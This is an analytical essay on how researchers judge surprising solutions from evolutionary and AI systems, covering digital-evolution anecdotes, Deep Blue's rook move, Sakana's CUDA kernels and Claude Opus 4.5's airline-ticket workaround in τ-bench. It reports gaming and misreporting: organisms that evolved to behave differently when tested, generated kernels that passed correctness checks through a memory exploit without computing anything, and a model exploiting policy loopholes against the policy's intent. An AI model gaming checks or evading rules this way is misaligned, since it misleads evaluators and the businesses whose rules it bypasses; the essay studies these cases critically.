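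Like Thompson's circuit, the spinning robots evolved on physical hardware, so a flawed simulator could not have inflated their scores. Spinning worked despite differences between robots, whereas the circuit depended on the quirks of one chip. Evaluation in the real world therefore rules out simulator errors, but it doesn't show whether a solution will work elsewhere.

### A step counter and an alternating menu

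Laura Grabowski and her colleagues evolved digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism could sense whether a nutrient was underneath it and whether the trail turned left or right, but not whether it had reached the end. It earned rewards for covering more of the trail and lost a little for stepping off it. The researchers thought the best possible organism would take one step too many and incur the small penalty. But in one run, an organism got a perfect score. When the researchers analyzed it, they found that it had evolved a step counter and stopped exactly where the trail did.

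Lehman and colleagues call this solution unexpectedly elegant. They are less pleased with a set of neural networks that Kai Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune evolved to study learning. The networks had to learn during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. The best ones had hardly any connections and ignored most of their sensor input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, and the networks had evolved to do the opposite of whatever had earned the last reward. The researchers prevented this by randomising the order.

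Both solutions exploit a regularity in the set-up, the length of the trail in one case and the alternation of the objects in the other. Each got a perfect or near-perfect result that should have been impossible with the information it used. The verdicts differ because the experiments had different aims. Grabowski's team wanted organisms that navigated the trail, and counting steps is a way to navigate. Ellefsen's team wanted to study learning, which the alternation made unnecessary.

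The praise for the step counter may also depend on the trail having a fixed length. Lehman and colleagues describe the organism as stopping after a fixed number of steps, so it would presumably stop in the wrong place on a longer or shorter trail. A designer who wanted an organism for trails of any length would have had good reason to treat the counter as the other team treated the alternation trick.

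### What separated the praised solutions from the rejected ones

Robert Feldt began with much the same suspicion as Hodjat. His aircraft brakes seemed too good for such a difficult problem, while Hodjat's program seemed to have too few rules. Feldt found that numbers were overflowing to zero, but Hodjat found that his program worked. Designers evidently can't tell from how surprised they are whether they will find an error or a working solution.

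Having an explanation doesn't distinguish the accepted solutions from the rejected ones either. The overflow fully explains the perfect brake scores, and it is also the reason for rejecting the brakes. In Marc Schoenauer's case, the expert could reject the heaps of polyhedral rock without working out how they had satisfied the geological criterion.

The same kind of inspection can lead to opposite verdicts. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He then scored them by how far above the ground their initially lowest block rose. Some very tall creatures now scored almost ten times better. Video showed that such a creature was a long pole with a few large blocks at the top. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung high into the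 air.

Krcah's pole and Cully's elbow-walker both turned upside down and satisfied their measures, but only the elbow-walker also passes a different measure of the intended result. An observer who ignores its feet and tracks its body still sees it get from one place to another. The pole doesn't jump by any ordinary standard, since its top only falls. Similarly, Hodjat's rules give the right outputs no matter who scores them, while a brake that produces enormous forces would wreck a real aircraft, whatever the simulator calculates.

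This is a practical test when the designer can state the intended result separately from the score. It is less useful for the step counter and the forced gripper, where people can agree on what happened but still disagree about whether the experiment allowed it.

A second measurement can also stop being independent if the search selects for solutions that pass it. Charles Ofria wanted to study digital organisms that could not improve their rate of replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

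Ofria changed the inputs to match those of the normal environment. The organisms then evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line as the organisms lived and removing any that replicated faster than their ancestors.

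Hodjat's check was safer for two reasons. His team ran it on a finished solution, so the search could not adapt to it. It also covered every case, so a solution could not pass and then fail on an untested one. Most checks on robots and large programs have at best the first advantage.

### When a colleague's explanation changed the verdict

In two of the collected stories, a researcher dismissed a result, then changed their mind after a colleague explained why it mattered. Both involved Aevol, a simulation of how genomes evolve. Antoine Frénoy, then a master's student, was studying organisms that secreted a substance that helped their neighbours. When the researchers increased the fitness penalty for producing it, most populations quickly lost the genes for secretion, but some kept them, even when they repeated that stage many times from the same starting population.

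Frénoy examined the genomes and found that the surviving genes often overlapped with genes essential to metabolism. A mutation that switched off secretion would probably have damaged metabolism as well. He had never heard of overlapping genes and thought they were probably an uninteresting artefact of Aevol. At a lab meeting, his colleagues told him that such genes exist in nature and that biologists do not fully understand how selection acts on them.

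Carole Knibbe had a similar experience when she met the bioinformatician Laurent Duret in a corridor. She told him that her project had produced only one clear signal, which she considered trivial: the sizes of both the coding and non-coding parts of the genome varied with the mutation rate. Duret replied that the result for the non-coding part was a scoop. Theory had predicted the relation only for the coding part. Knibbe's result led to further research and a more general mathematical model of genome evolution.

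Approval after explanation looks reasonable in both cases. Colleagues gave Frénoy and Knibbe facts from outside their experiments that they could look up and that bore on whether the results were interesting. The colleagues didn't have to persuade them that the simulations had produced the patterns, because both had already seen the patterns in their data. Overlapping genes do exist in nature, but that doesn't prove they protect cooperation there, and Dusan Misevic, who worked on the study, says in the Software Engineering Daily interview that their significance in nature is unclear.

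### How the stories were chosen

These cases can't show how often a solution that looks like an error turns out to be good. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital evolution mailing lists for stories, and Clune recalls the request as one for "amazingly hilarious events". For the journal version of their collection, they selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. An odd result that turned out to be an ordinary typing error had little chance of being included.

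Cases are especially likely to be missing if nobody noticed an exploit because its score looked normal, or if somebody deleted a good solution as a bug. Cully's team could easily have left the elbow gait's combination out of its search, and a more hurried team than Hodjat's might have thrown away the small rule set.

*EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, describes a project that came close to the second kind. A student evolving soft robots sent their supervisor a graph of the best score over the generations. It rose and levelled off, as such graphs do when the search is working well, so unlike Feldt's scores it gave no reason for suspicion. But the supervisor knew the problem was tricky and asked for a video, which showed the best robot exploiting a bug in the physics simulator to fly away.

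The order of events in the anecdotes also depends on what people remember. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about their own hindsight bias, and in the journal version they add that experimenters are generally well placed to report how surprised they were. That is fair, since nobody else could report it. But hindsight can also affect experimenters' memories of what they expected, and some of the experiments took place more than 20 years before the collection appeared.

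Clune gives this kind of drift as one reason for writing the stories down. In the interview he compares them to fishing stories in which the fish may have grown with each telling. He later describes a program that won a game of Connect Four by playing so far out that its opponent ran out of memory, but in the collection the game is five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. This slip is harmless because the trick is the same. A similar slip about whether Hodjat's team tested the rules before or after understanding them would matter much more, because the case's value as evidence depends on that order.

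## Praise that was later withdrawn: Deep Blue's rook move and Sakana's fast kernels

Babak Hodjat's team completely tested its small rule set before anyone could explain the rules. In two better-known cases, people praised a machine's work before they had tested it adequately, then withdrew the praise when they learned more. In 1997, Deep Blue played a chess move that seemed too deep for the world champion to follow, but one of the machine's designers said it came from a bug. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented a collection of programs as far faster than the standard versions, but some of them skipped computation they were supposed to do.

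### A rook move in a lost position

Deep Blue was a supercomputer that IBM built to play chess. In May 1997 it played six games in New York against Garry Kasparov, the world champion, who had beaten it the year before. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second. The next three were draws, and Deep Blue won the sixth game and the match.

Deep Blue was already losing the first game when it made its 44th move. Kasparov had two pawns side by side near the end of the board, where a pawn can become a queen. Deep Blue moved a rook to Kasparov's side of the board. Kasparov pushed one of the pawns forward, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

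Fifteen years later, the statistician Nate Silver published an explanation of the rook move in his book *The Signal and the Noise*. His source was Murray Campbell, one of the three IBM scientists who designed Deep Blue. Finley reported in Wired that Campbell told Silver the machine had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random. Coldewey adds in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* that the engineers thought they had already fixed the bug, and quotes Campbell as saying that Kasparov "didn't come up with the theory that the move it played was a bug".

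According to Ubergizmo (2012), Kasparov could not see what the move was for and concluded instead that Deep Blue was playing at a higher level than he was. Silver said in a documentary that the move was "so bad that Kasparov thought it was good". ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* quotes this line and takes it to imply that Deep Blue was looking much deeper into positions than any human could. Deep Blue had given no reason for the move, and people supplied the explanation themselves.

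It was reasonable to suspect a hidden purpose, since Deep Blue searched through huge numbers of possible moves. But a baffling move is also what a bug would produce. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the search chooses 99 per cent of Deep Blue's moves and a bug chooses the other 1 per cent. Suppose also that a champion cannot see the point of 2 per cent of the searched moves and 80 per cent of the random ones. After a move that baffles the champion, the odds of search against bug are

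(0.99 × 0.02) : (0.01 × 0.80) = 0.0198 : 0.0080, or about 2.5 to 1.

The move is still more likely to have come from the search than from a malfunction. But the odds favored the search by 99 to 1 before the move, so the champion should now take a malfunction much more seriously. According to Silver, Kasparov took his bafflement as evidence of the machine's depth.

Nobody on Kasparov's side could have tested that explanation at the time. Deep Blue's detailed logs might have shown how it chose the move, but IBM delayed their release until after it had decommissioned the machine, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*. Another chess program might have rated the move as pointless, but anyone who believed that Deep Blue calculated further ahead could have dismissed that result. In May 1997 people had no program that they trusted to calculate further ahead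 than Deep Blue, whereas KataGo eventually provided a check on AlphaGo's move 37.

### Whether the bug affected the match

In the popular story, the rook move unnerved Kasparov and cost him the match. UALR Public Radio (2014) links the move to the second game, which Kasparov resigned, learning only afterwards that he could have drawn. If he had come to believe that Deep Blue calculated almost perfectly, he might not have looked for a mistake in its play.

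Campbell himself claimed only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". The Conversation describes the idea that the bug decided the match as speculation, and notes that IBM fixed the bug before the second game. Boyd (2015) thinks that the move clearly affected Kasparov, but that nobody will ever fully understand its effect on his play.

The second game gave Kasparov another reason to overestimate the machine. At one point, Deep Blue could have won pawns but played a quiet bishop move that prevented a counterattack. Kasparov and many others thought this too sophisticated for a computer and suspected that a human had intervened. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes him as writing after the match that the machine had refused "a decisive short-term advantage" and showed "a very human sense of danger". This fits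 the bishop move but can hardly describe the rook move, because Deep Blue was losing the first game and had no such advantage to refuse. The bug may have added to Kasparov's doubts, but the evidence that it changed the result is weak.

Later accounts often confuse the two games. World Chess' *A Documentary about the Epic Match Between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue* (2014) places the famous 44th move in the second game. Some of the confusion may have arisen because Deep Blue's 44th move in that game was also a mistake, a king move that gave Kasparov the chance to draw.

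Finley makes a more consequential mix-up. He quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who called a Deep Blue move "incredibly refined" because the machine was defending while ahead, and attributes that move to the bug. Deep Blue was behind when it made the rook move, so Seirawan was almost certainly praising its play in the second game. Readers could easily conclude that the bishop move was also random, when it was a strong move that Deep Blue chose by calculation.

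Kasparov eventually revised his opinion of the whole match. In a December 2016 podcast, after researching the match for a book, he said he had gained respect for the Deep Blue team but thought less of both his own play and Deep Blue's. This judgment is broader than the story about the bug supports, and he based it on a study of all the games.

### The kernels that Sakana announced

Neural networks spend much of their time on large arithmetic operations, such as multiplying one table of numbers by another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) speeds this up by running thousands of small calculations at once in parallel threads. A GPU kernel is the program that tells each thread which numbers to read, what to calculate and where to write the result. CUDA is the platform for writing kernels for Nvidia's GPUs.

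Most researchers use PyTorch, a software library with ready-made kernels for common operations, rather than writing their own. A specialist can sometimes write a faster one, for instance by combining two operations so that the GPU doesn't have to store an intermediate result in memory and read it back. Few people have this skill. Small speedups add up because companies run the same operations so many times.

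*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates the job with large language models. A model first translates a PyTorch operation into a CUDA kernel, and the system compares the kernel's output with PyTorch's. If the outputs match, several models propose faster versions in batches of four. The system gives them earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and measurements of how each one ran. It samples 40 kernels per operation. The system measures success by speed-up, which is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's, so a kernel that takes half as long has a speed-up of 2x.

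The team tried the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 PyTorch tasks that range from single operations to whole networks. It reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52x on those tasks and 1.34x over all 250. These gains are modest, but Sakana's announcement was of kernels 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The project page of Lange and colleagues listed even larger speed-ups, up to 381x for one operation and 147x for another. Readers can learn little about results like these from a median, because a few absurdly high scores barely change it.

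Unlike Deep Blue, Sakana's system produced explanations. The February paper prints notes that the language models wrote about their kernels for ResNet18, an image-recognition network. One note attributes a gain to merging two steps, which reduces memory accesses, and another describes the use of fast shared memory. The team reported a 1.44x speed-up for the best of these kernels. The techniques are standard and the notes may well be accurate. But they describe what a kernel is supposed to do, and someone still has to measure whether the saved time comes from that.

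### Kernels that passed without doing the work

Sakana released about 30,000 kernels and described more than 17,000 of them as verified, meaning that their output had matched PyTorch's. Anyone with a suitable GPU could run the kernels outside Sakana's evaluation code, and users of X did so within days. In a post dated 22 February, two days after the paper, the company credited a user called @main_horse with helping to show that the system had found a way to "cheat", according to Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025).

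Sakana said in its statement that the evaluation code contained a memory exploit that, in a number of cases, let the system avoid the correctness check. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, commented that the system had essentially "marked its own homework".

KernelBench's developers have documented an exploit of this kind, in which kernels do no work and reuse memory from the PyTorch version. The evaluation code runs the PyTorch version, and the GPU writes the right answer to memory. The code saves a copy for the comparison and may then release the original memory without wiping it. If the new kernel's output is assigned to the same block, the right answer is already there. The kernel can then do nothing, return the block, and pass the comparison with a very short run time. In ordinary use, the same kernel would return whatever was left in memory.

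The check therefore depended on something the search could influence. Sakana's largest speed-ups deserved as much suspicion as the perfect scores of Robert Feldt's aircraft brakes. Specialists write PyTorch's kernels, which leaves little room for a hundredfold gain on a common operation.

The company apologised, tightened its evaluation code and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said the system had "cheated" and that he expected the corrected improvement to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", or 1.1x to 2x, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which summarises a Nikkei Asia report.

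### What the revised paper changed

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, in September 2025. They ran an updated system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13x. The average fell to 1.49x after they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated, almost 90 of the 200.

| Speed-up | What it measures | Date |
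|---|---|---|
| Up to 381x | The best single operation on the project page | February 2025 |
| 1.52x | Median over the 186 successful tasks | February 2025 |
| 1.34x | Median over all 250 tasks | February 2025 |
| 3.13x | Average over 200 tasks, updated system | September 2025 |
| 1.49x | The same average without contaminated tasks | September 2025 |

The two September averages are comparable, and more than two thirds of the apparent gain over PyTorch, 1.64 of the 2.13 above break-even, disappeared when the contaminated tasks were removed. The table's 1.52x figure should not be compared with 1.49x, because the first is a median of successes and the second is an average from a different system.

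"Contaminated" covers several faults. Some tasks have outputs so close to zero that rounding errors can hide a wrong answer. Others have outputs that hardly change when the input does, so a kernel can pass by returning a constant. Many more use a needlessly slow PyTorch version as the baseline.

Lange and Sun's team prints two kernels as examples of cheating. One performs a multiplication by a diagonal matrix and the other a fused 3D convolution. The February abstract had highlighted speed-ups of 50x or more for these two kinds of operation.

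The first of these kernels multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, by another matrix. With an *N* × *N* diagonal matrix and an *N* × *M* second matrix, ordinary multiplication takes *N*²*M* products, nearly all of them with zero. Multiplying each row of the second matrix by its diagonal entry takes only *NM*. The kernel uses this shortcut and runs 51 times faster than the baseline, which doesn't. It seems harsh to call this kernel a cheat, since it computes what the task asks for by the sensible method. But the speed-up is misleading, because the baseline was badly written and could have used the same shortcut in PyTorch.

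The convolution kernel has a stranger result, a speed-up of about 124x. The task first performs a 3D convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring values in a block of data, and averages the results into a single channel. It then applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1:

softmax(*x*ᵢ) = exp(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*x*ⱼ).

A list with one number gives exp(*x*) / exp(*x*) = 1, whatever *x* is. The final steps take the hyperbolic tangent and multiply by a scaling factor, so every correct output is tanh(1) times that factor, and the kernel just writes this constant.

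The kernel's code still contains loops for the convolution, with comments about optimising memory access, but the output never uses their result. A reader who skimmed the comments might credit the speed to clever memory handling. The real reason, given in a comment further down, is that softmax of a single value is always 1, which one line of algebra confirms. The kernel's answer is therefore correct on this task, but its speed is not evidence that the system can write fast convolutions.

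The kernels that used the memory exploit are worse than either example because they depend on data the evaluation left in memory and give wrong answers without it.

To catch such cases, the September team built a new benchmark, robust-kbench. It tests each kernel with several starting values and input shapes, whereas KernelBench had used a single input configuration. It also measures running time in more than one way and includes the backward pass, the calculations needed to train a network. Language models screen kernels for likely errors with 73 to 82 per cent accuracy, but kernels that pass still have to run on a real GPU.

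Under these conditions, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times faster than PyTorch's in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass. The system had tuned each kernel for one input shape, so the team also timed some of them on other shapes. A ResNet kernel kept its advantage, but kernels for two simpler operations lost some of theirs. Sakana's system can evidently produce faster code, but even these more reliable speed-ups can depend on the input shape.

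### Why one correction took days and the other took years

Both corrections replaced a flattering explanation with an account of a fault, but Sakana's was much easier to confirm. To test whether a kernel uses leftover memory, someone can fill the output space with nonsense before running it. A kernel that relies on leftovers will return the nonsense instead of overwriting it with the right answer. The person running this test doesn't have to trust Sakana, @main_horse or the notes that a language model wrote.

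The theory that the rook move came from deep calculation could not be tested in a similar way. If an expert found no purpose in the move, believers could say it was too deep for the expert to see, so the failure seemed to support the theory. Even Campbell's correction, which attributed the move to a bug, is harder to confirm than Sakana's, because outsiders cannot rerun Deep Blue and trigger the bug. His account deserves more weight than Kasparov's guess mainly because he helped design the machine and had no obvious reason to invent a fault in it.

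In both cases, people were also judging the system's general ability. The rook move came in a lost position and hardly affected the first game, but it suggested how well Deep Blue might play in the next five. Few people needed a faster way to multiply by a diagonal matrix, but a 50x speed-up suggested that an AI system could outdo expert programmers. Once the faults were found, the solutions no longer supported these larger claims, which could still be true for other reasons. Deep Blue did go on to win the match, and Sakana's system did produce some faster kernels.

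Designers can withdraw too much praise when a fault explains a surprising solution, so they first need to find out which of the system's solutions the fault affects. Deep Blue's bug explains the rook move but not the bishop move in the second game, although Finley's article doesn't clearly distinguish the two. The memory exploit discredits the Sakana kernels that used it, but the diagonal-matrix kernel still gives the right answers.

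Researchers who reuse Sakana's archive now have to check each kernel individually. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which studies agents that optimise code, including GPU kernels, instead tests the agents on tasks set aside for that purpose.

The agents in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* cannot tune their code to those tasks, so a gain that appears only on the agents' own measure counts as a warning.

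*Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a review of Sakana's kernel archive. For each of 59 problems, the researchers start with the fastest supposedly correct kernel. If they find that it games the test or merely calls PyTorch's own operations, they reject it and try the next fastest, until they accept a kernel or run out of candidates.

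## Claude Opus 4.5 and the airline ticket rule

Anyone who doubted Sakana's kernels could run them again, but rerunning would not have helped with a case Anthropic described in November 2025. In a test, its new model Claude Opus 4.5 played an airline's customer-service agent. The customer had a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, and wanted to fly two days later than booked. The airline's policy forbade changes to basic economy flights. Claude upgraded the ticket to a better cabin and then changed the flight.

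The expected answer was a refusal, so the test scored this as a failure. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic called the route "insightful (and legitimate)" and praised it as creative problem solving, but added that clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking in other contexts. Nobody doubted that the route worked, so the reversal was only about whether Claude was allowed to take it.

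### How the test reached its verdict

Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, an AI company, introduced the first version of the test in *τ-bench* (2024). A language model plays the customer and follows hidden instructions about who the customer is and what they want. The model under test receives the airline's policy and tools for looking up and changing bookings. *τ²-Bench* (2025) kept the airline and retail sections and added one on telecoms.

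At the end of a conversation, a program compares the bookings database with the state that the test's authors expect. The score is

*r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output),

where each factor is 0 or 1. The action factor is 1 only if the database matches exactly, and the output factor is 1 only if the agent told the customer everything required. When the expected answer is a refusal, any change to the reservation makes the score 0, however pleased the customer is.

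This method works only if every task has exactly one right outcome. Yao and colleagues looked for ambiguities by running an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, reading what it did and rewriting the customer's instructions until they were certain none remained. But that agent solved only 32.4 per cent of the airline tasks. Its runs could reveal only the alternative routes it tried, and a more capable model might find others.

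The authors concede that a full score does not prove that an agent followed the policy, since it might have skipped a required confirmation. Claude's upgrade raises the possibility that an agent can also score 0 without breaking the policy. Claude's route failed the test but arguably satisfied the written policy, whereas GenProg's empty list passed its tests but defeated the researchers' intention. Claude's route could be specification gaming if the specification is the policy, but it is hard to call it reward hacking in this test because Claude got no reward.

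### The policy, clause by clause

The table uses the 2024 wording of the policy. The sentence about cabin changes that Claude cited in 2025 is almost identical.

| Step | What the policy states | Does the wording allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the flight on a basic economy ticket | "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" | No |
| Upgrade the ticket to economy | All reservations, including basic economy, "can change cabin without changing the flights", and the customer pays the difference | Yes |
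| Change the flight on the upgraded ticket | Other reservations can change flights if the origin, destination and trip type stay the same | Yes, if the ticket now counts as economy |

The phrase "without changing the flights" may tell customers that they can change cabin and keep their flights, or it may mean that they can change cabin only if the flights stay the same. On the second reading, an agent who upgrades a ticket in order to change the flight is at least evading the clause. Claude's printed reasoning shows that it noticed the difficulty that the customer wanted to change the flights and not just the cabin. It then split the request into two transactions.

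The policy also leaves open whether "basic economy" describes the ticket as the customer bought it or as it now stands. If the restriction stays with the original purchase, a customer who upgrades gets a better seat but still can't change flights. The test's sample reservation has a single field for the cabin and none for the original fare class, which favours reading the term as the ticket's current status, as Claude's solution requires.

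Another clause bars the agent from providing "procedures not provided by the user or available tools", which a strict reader could apply to Claude's two-step plan. But Yao and colleagues don't object to every workaround, since they illustrate their test with an agent that offers one itself. It tells a basic economy customer that it can't change the flight but can cancel the booking and make a new one, because the booking is less than 24 hours old. In that example, however, the policy explicitly lets all customers cancel within 24 hours. No clause states that an upgrade lifts the ban on changing flights.

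Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a longer technical document about the model, reports that Claude also got round the ban by cancelling and rebooking. Anthropic calls this a loophole too, although it is the test's recommended solution within 24 hours of booking.

The booking software can't resolve the question because, according to the policy, its tools don't check the rules on flight changes. It would process a forbidden change just as it would a permitted one. By contrast, AlphaGo's move 37 was clearly legal, and KataGo could evaluate its quality because both programs were designed to win at Go. A stronger model could offer another reading of the airline's policy but couldn't determine what the airline meant.

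### What the customer pays

The approval looks best justified if the customer keeps the better seat. Yao and colleagues give sample fares for a flight from Philadelphia to New York. On 16 May, basic economy costs $87 and economy costs $122. On 18 May, they cost $91 and $186. Suppose a passenger with a basic economy ticket wants to move from the 16th to the 18th, and the airline charges the fare difference at each step.

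The upgrade costs 122 − 87 = $35, and the later flight adds 186 − 122 = $64. The passenger has then paid $186 in total, the full economy fare for the new date, and the airline can resell the earlier seat. Kemmis notes in *Ask a Travel Nerd* that airlines don't really want customers to book basic economy. If the ban on changes exists to push people towards more expensive tickets, a passenger who pays for economy has done what the airline wanted, and an agent who refused would have lost the airline the customer and the extra payment.

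But the system card mentions that Claude's route could include a downgrade after the flight change. If the airline refunds the difference, the passenger gets back 186 − 91 = $95. The whole detour then costs

35 + 64 − 95 = $4,

which is exactly the difference between the two basic economy fares. The passenger ends up with a basic economy seat on another day and has paid only the difference in fare. This is the transaction that the policy forbids, and the airline has not sold a better seat. The argument that the customer paid for the change therefore supports only the version without the downgrade.

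Reading the policy one step at a time would also undermine the rules on cancellation. Under the 2024 policy, customers can always cancel business tickets. After 24 hours, they can cancel basic economy tickets only if the airline has cancelled the flight or their insurance covers the reason. A customer with a basic economy ticket could upgrade to business, cancel and ask for a full refund. Anthropic does not report that Claude did this, but doing so would rely on the same idea, that an upgrade removes the restrictions on the original ticket. The policy calls its cancellation rules strict, and it is hard to believe they were meant to let customers avoid them by upgrading just before they cancel.

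The rule's wording probably allows Claude to upgrade the ticket and then change the flight, at least if "basic economy" refers to the current cabin. The rule's purpose counts against the downgrade version and makes it unclear whether the simple upgrade is acceptable. The route that Anthropic praised may therefore be legitimate, but the policy doesn't justify calling it that with confidence.

### Whose approval counts

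The designers here are the people who wrote the test, not Anthropic, which trained Claude but did not set the task. They recorded refusal as the expected response before Claude produced its solution or any explanation, so it is good evidence of what they intended. But they may have expected a refusal only because they saw no permitted alternative, not because they had considered the upgrade and rejected it.

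Anthropic says in the system card that the policy was "designed to prevent" the outcome Claude reached. This is more critical than the announcement, but Anthropic was inferring the purpose of a rule someone else wrote.

The airline is fictional, so it has no fares department to ask about the rule. The customer was also a language model, which in Anthropic's runs was an earlier Claude, Opus 4.1. A real airline could explain its rule, and might even approve an unauthorised change afterwards, as a principal can sometimes ratify an agent's act in law. The combination of rules is realistic enough. According to American Airlines' *Basic Economy*, these fares are non-changeable unless the fare rules state otherwise, but passengers can buy cabin upgrades from 24 hours before departure. An American Airlines agent unsure whether an upgrade lifted the ban on changes could ask the airline.

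The US standards agency, NIST, published a different approach on 28 November 2025. It says a solution undermines the validity of a measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended or understood. By this standard, Claude's solution was unintended and the zero was defensible. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate question, so its approach doesn't settle whether Claude behaved badly. NIST also warns that loopholes can put models that keep to the intent of a task at a disadvantage, though in the airline test the model that used the loophole was the one penalised.

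### An approver with something to gain

Anthropic, which sells access to Claude, used the failed airline task to promote the model. It introduced the story with the claim that the model's capabilities "outpace some of the benchmarks", and followed it by saying that testers and customers had noticed the same creativity. Anthropic also chose which failure to present. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1 per cent on the airline section, so about three in ten attempts failed, and probably few of the others would have made the model look as good.

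Approval is evidence of permission only if the approver would probably have withheld it from a forbidden solution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neutral judge approves 80 per cent of permitted routes and 20 per cent of forbidden ones. The judge's approval multiplies the odds that a route was permitted by 80/20 = 4. If a company with a product to sell approves 95 per cent of permitted routes and 76 per cent of forbidden ones, its approval multiplies the odds by only 95/76 = 1.25. The company may be sincere, but its approval is weak evidence because it approves most forbidden routes too.

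Claude, the product being announced, also supplied the explanation. In the reasoning that Anthropic prints in the announcement, Claude concludes that the upgrade is "a legitimate path within the policy". Anthropic also uses the word "legitimate" and gives no separate argument for it. Readers can check Claude's steps against the clauses it mentions, but Claude doesn't discuss the purpose of the ban in the printed passage.

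Anthropic was much less flattering in the system card that accompanied the launch. It wrote that Claude had exploited technical loopholes even when this conflicted with the apparent intent of the policies, and it described a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. It also wrote that empathy seemed to drive the behaviour. When a customer needed to reschedule after a death in the family, Claude's reasoning included "This is heartbreaking". These admissions deserve more weight than the praise, because a company gains less from telling business customers that its model may work around their rules.

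Anthropic then tried a more explicit policy, which stated that the intent was to prevent any path to modification, and the loophole behaviour disappeared. This is encouraging for companies that want to use Claude, since the model followed the rule's purpose once it was stated. But the new wording is not evidence of what the old wording permitted.

Anthropic also made its own version of the airline section, which corrected several faults in the tasks and grading, including the treatment of loopholes.

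| Model | Original score | Corrected score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% | 17.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 77.4% | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63% | 77.9% | 14.9 |

Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 0.1 points on the original test and by 10.4 points on the corrected one. A company that corrects a test of its own products has an interest in the result, but these figures don't show how much of the gain came from accepting the upgrade route. Opus 4.1 gained almost as much as Opus 4.5, and the test did need repair. *Benchmark*, a Princeton page about the original airline tasks, lists 24 of the 50 as having known issues, such as wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy.

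Anthropic published both sets of scores, sent its corrections to the test's authors, and advised against using the airline section to compare models or to measure how well they follow policies. These steps make its approval easier to scrutinise, because other people can examine the corrections without relying on Anthropic's opinion of Claude.

Press coverage added little independent support. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) called the upgrade a "legitimate loophole" and an example of the creative problem solving that enterprises look for. But the enterprise in this scenario is the airline, which might not want an agent that finds ways around its fare rules. The Decoder more carefully attributed the account to Anthropic and reported that the expected answer was to deny the request.

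### Later comments and corrections

Anthropic returned to the case in January 2026 in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, writing that Claude had "failed" the evaluation as written but had found "a better solution for the user". That is plausible, since the customer could now travel on the day they wanted. But it doesn't show that the solution was permitted, because a solution can be better for the customer and still break the airline's rule.

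In the same post, Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Two airline employees could easily disagree about the upgrade, particularly if one looked after customers and the other revenue. If they did, the task needed clearer rules by Anthropic's standard, and their disagreement would be as much a reason to doubt a confident verdict of "legitimate" as to doubt the test's score of zero.

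The test has since changed. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training language models, used a release of the test with more than 75 corrections to the airline and retail tasks. It isn't clear from that number alone how the test now treats the upgrade. If the test's designers have decided to accept or forbid the route, that settles the matter for later models, but Claude was working from the earlier policy.

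## Experiments on how outcomes and explanations change judgement

When Anthropic called Claude's ticket upgrade legitimate, it already knew what the customer had gained and had read Claude's reasons for thinking the policy allowed the upgrade. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such knowledge changes people's judgements. Their experiments use wars, operations, patents and word puzzles. None involves AI, but they put people in much the same position as a designer who has just learned the answer.

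### Learning how it turned out

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, republished 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on a little-known event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that gave the outcome, but each group got a different outcome, so three of the four read a false one. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

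| Outcome | Estimate by students who knew no outcome | Estimate by students who had read that this happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

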